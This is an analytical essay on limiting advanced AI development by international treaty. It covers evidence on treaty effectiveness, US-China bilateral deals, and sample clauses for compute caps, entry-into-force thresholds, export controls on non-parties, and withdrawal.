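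*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of a deal between two racing blocs depends on how much the first to break it improves its chance of winning. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that this stability can change after the deal is signed. In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret development costs no more than either rival gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a rival that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

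In one example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means a bilateral deal could be sound when two governments sign it but not two years later. Gan also gives a reason for the leading country to consider a pause. A follower learns partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

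### Treaties that ask for little

A limit can bind the leading powers without changing much of what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They argue that states mostly obey treaties because most treaties are shallow, much as a school orchestra makes few mistakes if it plays only easy pieces.

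Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because countries gain more by cheating on them. In a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

By this standard some bilateral deals achieved little. Two powers can reach a deal quickly if it doesn't require them to change their plans. SALT I froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, according to Downs and colleagues.

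Downs and colleagues also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, partly because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. But companies that expected limits had a reason to cut early, so the early cuts do not show that they would have cut without a treaty. The complete phase-out that followed also went much further than the 1987 text.

The paper's main example of a deep arms treaty is the Washington Naval Treaty, which several parties violated. The paper wrongly counts the *Yamato* as a violation, since Japan began building it only after the treaty had expired. But the overweight cruisers were real violations, and the treaty set no penalty for them.

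The successes in the comparison also differ in depth. Of the four that followed a deal among leading powers, only the battleship treaty and, less clearly, the chemical convention required large changes from the states that wrote them. The 1963 ban moved tests underground, and the United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the biological convention. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small membership may make deep rules easier to enforce because it leaves out states that would often break them, but they say they do not know whether states face this trade-off between depth and size.

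### Which treaties have measurable effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest statistical evidence. It draws on 224 studies of treaties' effects, found by screening 24,096 records. Its main analysis combines 199 estimates from the 82 better studies, covering 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

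Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice linked to better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results.

This suggests that an AI limit should not rely on verification alone. Inspectors can reveal a breach, but other states still have to impose consequences for it. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but that is weak enforcement if one of them thinks it is about to win a race.

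Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators water down a text until everyone can accept it. This pattern, which they call suggestive, supports negotiating in small groups rather than in universal talks. It is not evidence about bilateral deals, because the review covered only treaties among more than two countries. The review also did not compare treaties that followed a deal between leading powers with treaties that did not.

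The finding of no effect should also be treated with caution. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect can therefore score higher than a large one if it was measured in a larger study. Arms treaties are especially hard to study this way, because there is little to measure when a treaty prevents a war. The 53 treaties studied are also a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist.

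### Few cases, famous cases and a common cause

The thirteen cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Seven of them concern nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and Washington and Moscow dominated most of those negotiations. A single change in relations between the two governments could therefore affect several cases at once.

Writers also tend to study the same treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the INF Treaty, START and the chemical and biological weapons conventions among the models for limits on military AI. Washington and Moscow negotiated important terms of all four bilaterally, so these treaties cannot show what happens without such a deal.

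Less famous cases give mixed evidence. The ban on blinding lasers came out of a consensus forum and still binds the major powers, but their armies had little to give up. The talks on a plastics treaty have failed. *Navigating the plastic crisis* attributes that failure to weakening commitments to a common good, and warns against focusing only on institutions or the balance of power between states.

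A more serious problem is that great powers' interests could cause both the bilateral deal and the treaty. If two governments no longer want a weapon, they will easily agree with each other and sign a wider ban, even if the first agreement does nothing to bring about the second. Chemical weapons fit this explanation well. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, both before the two countries' 1989 memorandum.

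Data on treaties in general also point to the influence of large states. *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compiles about 71,000 bilateral and 6,000 multilateral treaties from 1800 to 2020 and finds that leading powers signed a disproportionate share. It attributes this to other countries adopting policies like those of a large economy in order to trade with it. But most of the treaties are economic agreements, and counting signatures does not show whether bilateral deals made multilateral ones possible.

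Explanations based on interests can also become circular. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some scholars call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' preferences were close to the common interest. This describes the Community better in 1990 than in 1986, when it was the main opponent of deep cuts. If a problem can be recognized as benign only after states have solved it, the label does not help predict which duties will stall.

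Some bilateral deals did influence the multilateral treaties that followed. Wording from the 2014 climate announcement by the United States and China reappeared in the Paris Agreement, and shared interests alone would not explain that. The London naval treaty of 1930 may be another example, since it followed a settlement between Britain and the United States.

The two explanations have different implications for AI diplomacy. If deals cause treaties, diplomats should press Washington and Beijing to reach one. If interests cause both, a deal that neither government wants would achieve little, and it would be more useful to change how each sees its own risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes the second view. It expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and thinks the most important decisions will come from within the two countries, not from talks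 between them. This resembles the American position on ozone. Such unilateral action would be enough only if each government feared its own AI systems more than losing its lead.

### Pressure from other states

Multilateral duties may also push great powers into bilateral talks. Climate is the clearest example. In 2014, the United States and China announced their targets about a year before the deadline that all parties to the climate convention had set for a new agreement. Without that deadline, they would have had less reason to settle anything that year.

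The American, British and Soviet talks on nuclear testing also followed pressure from other states and years of public alarm about fallout. The duty to negotiate on chemical weapons dates from 1972, four years before the first bilateral talks. Other governments also made the two superpowers drop their plan to keep a small stock of these weapons for longer. A purely bilateral process would probably have left that plan in place.

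The evidence from nuclear arsenals is weaker, because the United States was already trying to start strategic arms talks before Mexico proposed the duty to disarm. The NPT's members have complained about Article VI for decades, but their pressure did not stop the last bilateral limits from expiring.

For AI it is too early to tell. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* argues that neither the bilateral dialogue nor the UN proposals are sufficient alone. It notes that 22 leaders issued a declaration calling for control of frontier AI only days before Trump and Xi announced their dialogue. This timing is weak evidence that the declaration had any influence, because MacCarthy and Schonander were already writing about the proposed dialogue in July, two months before the declaration appeared.

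## Turning a general duty on AI into treaty text

Diplomats who wanted to limit AI could start from the sentence "each party shall limit and, where necessary, reduce advanced AI capabilities". Governments could sign it without changing anything, because it does not settle what counts as advanced, who decides what is necessary or how to measure a capability. Diplomats would have to make about seven drafting decisions to turn it into a treaty. The indented clauses below are invented illustrations, not proposals by any government or researcher.

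### The duty and its deadline

The weakest words in the sentence are "where necessary". If each party judges necessity for itself, a government that looks at its AI industry and decides to reduce nothing has complied. An annex with numbers solves this:

> Each Party shall limit and, where Annex A so requires, reduce the capabilities of AI systems developed on its territory or by its companies.

If negotiators cannot agree on the annex in time, they can sign the duty alone and promise to keep talking. The NPT did this without a date, and the ozone resolution of 1985 set a target two years ahead. A date is easy to concede because missing it usually has no consequence. Drafters could add one:

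> The Parties shall adopt Annex A within 18 months of signature. If they do not, no Party shall permit the training of a model that uses more compute than the largest model declared at signature.

Without this fallback, delay favours whichever country is developing AI fastest. The fallback would shift that advantage to the country that is behind, because it could still train models up to the leader's size while the leader had to stop there. The leading government would therefore resist the fallback, and its rival might stall the talks to trigger it. A fallback binds only states that have ratified, so it has to go in the treaty and not in a side resolution.

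### The annex and the rule for changing it

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap every year, so the parties need a way to lower the cap in Annex A without a new round of ratifications. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, the cap has to fall by about 17% every two months just to hold capability steady.

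| Rule for changing the cap | Precedent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each party ratifies each change | Kyoto's rounds of targets | Slow, and different parties may have different caps |
| A vote binds every party | Montreal's adjustments | A government can lose a vote on a technology it considers vital |
| A change binds every party that does not object in time | Whaling convention of 1946 | The states that matter most can opt out, as Norway did from the whaling moratorium |
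| A small council decides | The MIRI draft | Other parties accept rules they cannot influence |
| The cap falls on a schedule unless the parties vote to stop it | Montreal's last CFC cut in the 1987 text | The schedule may not match real progress |

The last two rules can work together:

> On 1 January each year the cap in Annex A falls to one-third of its previous level, unless the Conference of the Parties sets another figure. The Conference decides by two-thirds of the Parties, including the United States and China. Its decision binds every Party after 60 days.

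Either of the two powers could block a different figure, and the scheduled cut would then go ahead. The permitted capability would shrink by a third each year if efficiency doubled annually, and would double each year if efficiency grew sixfold. The schedule is a guess and could be wrong, but the parties can correct it, which seems better than a fixed number that needs a new agreement every year.

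National legislatures may dislike approving a treaty whose numbers can change later. They have some experience with this because the EU's AI Act lets officials revise its compute threshold, though exceeding that threshold does not trigger a ban.

### Who could block the treaty

A clause modelled on the Montreal Protocol would bring the treaty into force once states with a set share of the world's AI computing capacity had ratified it. States that stayed out could keep the treaty from entering into force if together they held more than the remaining share, which is 50% of capacity for a threshold of 50%, 33% for 67%, and 10% for 90%.

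The newest estimates of national shares of AI compute come from customs and production records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The remaining 18% went to all other countries, as Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports for the period to June 2026.

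| Clause | United States alone (72%) | China alone (about 10%) | All other states together (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of capacity | Can block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 67% of capacity | Can block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 90% of capacity | Can block | Borderline | Can block |
| Names the United States and China, and requires any 20 others | Can block | Can block | Can block, if fewer than 20 ratify |

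At a threshold of 50% or 67%, American ratification alone would be enough. China and all other states together could not block the treaty, because they have only 28%. This advantage would have little practical value, since Washington would be very unlikely to ratify a limit that did not bind China.

At a 90% threshold, a point or two in China's share would change how easily it could block the treaty. If China has exactly 10%, the treaty could start without it only if every other state with AI chips ratified. If China has 9%, it could block the treaty with any partner that has slightly more than 1%. India would be enough if it has 1.6%, as the Indian news site ABP Live reports, but the origin of that figure is uncertain. The states outside the two leading powers have 18% between them, and they could also block the treaty if those holding more than 10 of these 18 points stayed out.

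China's share also depends on what the clause counts:

| Measure | United States | China | Could China alone block at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Borderline |
| Number of chips supplied, same period | – | 18% | Yes |
| Performance of known chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Yes |
| Compute owned by the country's companies, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | No |
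| Power capacity of AI data centres planned for 2030 | 73% | 5% | No |

The chip count comes from 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which attributes the gap between China's 18% of chips and 10% of compute to its reliance on weaker chip models. The cluster figures are an older estimate by Epoch AI. The Chinese ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the American one is the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The 2030 figures come from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) and are based on plans that companies have made public, so the figure for China is probably too low.

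These numbers are all too uncertain to show whether a superpower has a veto. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power). Including them brings China's share to about 8% on the middle estimate and more than 12% on the highest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, but describes the result as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their Chinese data as a lower bound.

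Countries' shares of compute also change over time. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that uses the same customs-based data, puts the American share of new compute at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). A share-based clause would therefore need a fixed base year, as Montreal's had, and a table of agreed shares. Governments would then argue over the table, and China might have to reveal smuggled chips to claim its veto.

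Naming the two states avoids all this:

> This treaty enters into force 30 days after the United States, China and any 20 other states have ratified it.

The clause requires no measurement and binds neither power before the other. Its drawback is that it gives China the same standing as the United States, which has about seven times its compute, and some American senators would resent that. It also does not account for a third country that might build frontier AI before the treaty takes effect. Even so, it is the better choice for a compute cap, because a cap that binds only one of the two powers would not last.

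### Forum and voting rule

A UN body that works by consensus would include both powers but give every member a veto. A vote in the General Assembly or at a conference could produce a treaty that neither power joins. A group of invited states could move faster but would have to persuade other states to join afterwards.

The existing AI groupings are poor venues for treaty talks because each belongs to either the United States or China, and neither would want to negotiate limits on itself in the other's group. The United States launched an alliance called Pax Silica in December 2025, and China countered in 2026 with its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*.

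A conference could instead use two voting rules:

> The Conference adopts the articles of this treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting. It adopts Annex A by the same majority, which must include the United States and China.

This resembles the NPT negotiations, where the superpowers controlled the core articles and other governments won changes elsewhere, including in Article VI. The smaller states could shape the rules on money, access and incident reports. They could reject a cap but could not impose one, which some would say amounts to a two-power veto.

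### States that develop frontier AI and states that do not

If every party had identical duties, most would be promising not to develop frontier AI that they cannot develop anyway. Their cooperation would still be necessary, because developers could move chips and staff to any country without controls. Drafters therefore need at least two groups of states and a rule for moving between them. The NPT limited its group of nuclear-weapon states to those that had tested a weapon before a fixed date, which India resented. The Montreal Protocol used a threshold for consumption of controlled substances per person, so a country could move from one group to the other. An AI treaty could use a quantity of compute as the threshold.

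The hard part is deciding which country a data centre belongs to. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, map the AI supply chain in 137 parts and separate a company's headquarters from the place where it works. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam, foreign and local companies together carry out four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one. Neither link proves that a government controls the activity. A duty based only on territory would miss an American company that trains a model abroad, and one based only on headquarters would miss a foreign-owned data centre. The clause has to cover both:

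> The duties in Part II apply to a Party if companies headquartered in its territory, or data centres located there, hold more AI chips than Annex B allows. Every other Party shall register its AI chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host training that Annex A forbids.

Other states would want something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Money is another option, since the ozone fund helped bring in China and India. A vote on the treaty's rules would also matter to many governments. Vashistha argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for and how it is governed.

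Promises of future benefits are hard to enforce, as *Treaty-Following AI* points out. A poorer state gives up its freedom to build when it joins, while the developers can stop sharing later. Drafters could tie the two together:

> If a Party with duties under Part II fails for one year to provide the access or funds in Annex C, the duties of the Parties entitled to them are suspended until it does.

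This gives the developers a reason to pay, but it also means that any dispute over money could create a gap in the treaty. Supplying more chips to more countries would also increase the number of sites to inspect. Remote access to computing in monitored data centres would be easier to check than chip deliveries, but recipients would depend on the data centres' owners.

### Non-parties

The treaty can ignore states that stay out, restrict trade with them or punish them. Trade restrictions have the best record, because the Montreal Protocol used them and also exempted outsiders that kept to its limits. An AI version would have to cover rented computing as well as chips:

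> No Party shall permit the sale of AI chips, or the rental of computing capacity above the level in Annex B, to users in a state outside this treaty, unless that state keeps to Annex A and admits inspectors.

Rentals matter because companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a US licence, and Chinese companies could then rent the computing power remotely. In November 2026 the United States added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The United States thus already does alone much of what this clause would require of all parties.

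Trade bans can be evaded, however. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern consistent with smuggling. A ban also has less force against a country that already faces one, though China still has something to lose because the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The United States designs most of the chips, so a ban would affect it mainly by cutting off the foreign factories and machines it depends on.

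### Duration and withdrawal

Governments can make a treaty permanent, give it a fixed term or renew it at intervals. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years and then became permanent, after which its members without nuclear weapons lost their leverage. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough. A short treaty is easier to sign, but companies would spend its term preparing for it to end.

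For withdrawal, the notice period matters less than what happens to the remaining parties. The Washington Naval Treaty ended for all five powers when one gave notice. Under the NPT, a withdrawal leaves everyone else bound. An AI cap needs the first rule for the two main developers and the second for other states:

> This treaty lasts for ten years and continues for further five-year periods unless the Conference decides otherwise. A Party may withdraw on six months' notice. If the United States or China withdraws, Annex A ceases to bind all Parties on the same day. Registration and inspections continue for the remaining Parties.

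Releasing all parties from the cap at once if either power leaves removes the fear of being the last to comply. It also makes either power's exit more damaging, so a government could threaten to leave to win concessions. Maintaining the chip registers would at least let the remaining parties restore a cap without having to locate the chips again.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing, opened later

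The United States and China could instead write the core of the treaty first and then bring in other countries, as Scher and colleagues propose. A cap on those two countries would cover about 82% of the compute supplied since 2022, and the researchers argue that a treaty can adapt faster when few parties must approve each change.

In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 draft treaty, proposes that the United States instead start by banning the development of superintelligence at home. It would then build an international agreement whose members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it. He argues that no government gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces. An American ban would show China that the United States was not just trying to hold it back. But the United States would also be making its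 main concession before China had offered anything, and the ban would bind no one else if the talks failed.

The main weakness of a bilateral start is that neither government has shown it wants a cap. A deal could also depend on two leaders who happen to get along well, as the climate understanding of 2014 did, and other countries might refuse terms they had no part in writing. For this sequence to work, both governments would have to fear an uncontrolled AI system more than they value a lead. Each would also have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres, and states with the remaining 18% of compute would have to join before developers moved there.

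### A framework convention with a developers' protocol

Singapore's proposal would let governments begin with testing standards and incident reports while they still disagree about limits. In his September speech, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan compared safeguards to a car's brakes and said rules give countries the confidence to "move faster and more effectively", according to Garekar. This argument makes a convention attractive to governments that want more AI, but it supports safety rules rather than a cap.

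Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention that does include limits, set at two levels of risk. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. The proposal defines both levels in words, so a later protocol would have to turn them into criteria that inspectors could check.

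A convention would give smaller states a role from the start, and its tests and registers would be ready if an accident changed the US or Chinese government's position. But governments could treat the convention itself as the achievement, holding yearly conferences for decades and citing them as evidence of action while models grew more capable.

This route requires the convention itself to set a date for the protocol, which Singapore has not proposed. The leading developers would also have to negotiate the protocol, but the United States rejects UN control of AI. Drafters could ease that problem by dropping a standard rule, found in the ozone convention, that a state can join a protocol only if it also joins the convention. The United States could then accept a compute cap without accepting the UN institutions around it.

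### A coalition of other states

If neither power acts, other states could try to force limits on both. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents met agreed standards. Miotti points to a stronger source of leverage, the chip supply chain's dependence on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

Conditions on market access can make a company test or modify what it sells, but the company could still train a larger model and use it only in its home country. Control over chips and machines could slow training. It would also affect China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Beijing might see a supply cut as an American policy carried out by others.

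The coalition's advantage is that it can act before the United States and China trust each other. Its members have too little compute to meet even a 50% threshold for entry into force, so their treaty would instead take effect after a set number of ratifications. It would at first bind only the members, who would influence others through their terms of sale.

Imposing those terms would be risky and expensive. Taiwan relies on American protection, and TSMC and ASML would lose their largest customers. The Netherlands signed the September declaration on frontier AI, but Japan and South Korea, which also supply essential parts and materials, did not. Liu and Turobov found that national AI policies tend to mention language models and investment but leave out materials, packaging and networking equipment, so some governments may not know what leverage they have.

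Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want to use a coalition for the opposite purpose. In *The Compute Coalition*, they argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A government in the supply chain would have to choose between helping the United States build faster and helping other states restrain it, and the first option offers investment and protection.

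The coalition could work only if Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea acted together while their products were still hard to replace, accepted the lost sales and withstood American retaliation. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But Huawei says that by 2031 a new design method could let it reach the chip density TSMC is aiming for in 2028, without the machines that China cannot import. If the method works, the coalition would lose much of its leverage over China but keep its leverage over the United States, which would then be even less willing to accept its terms.
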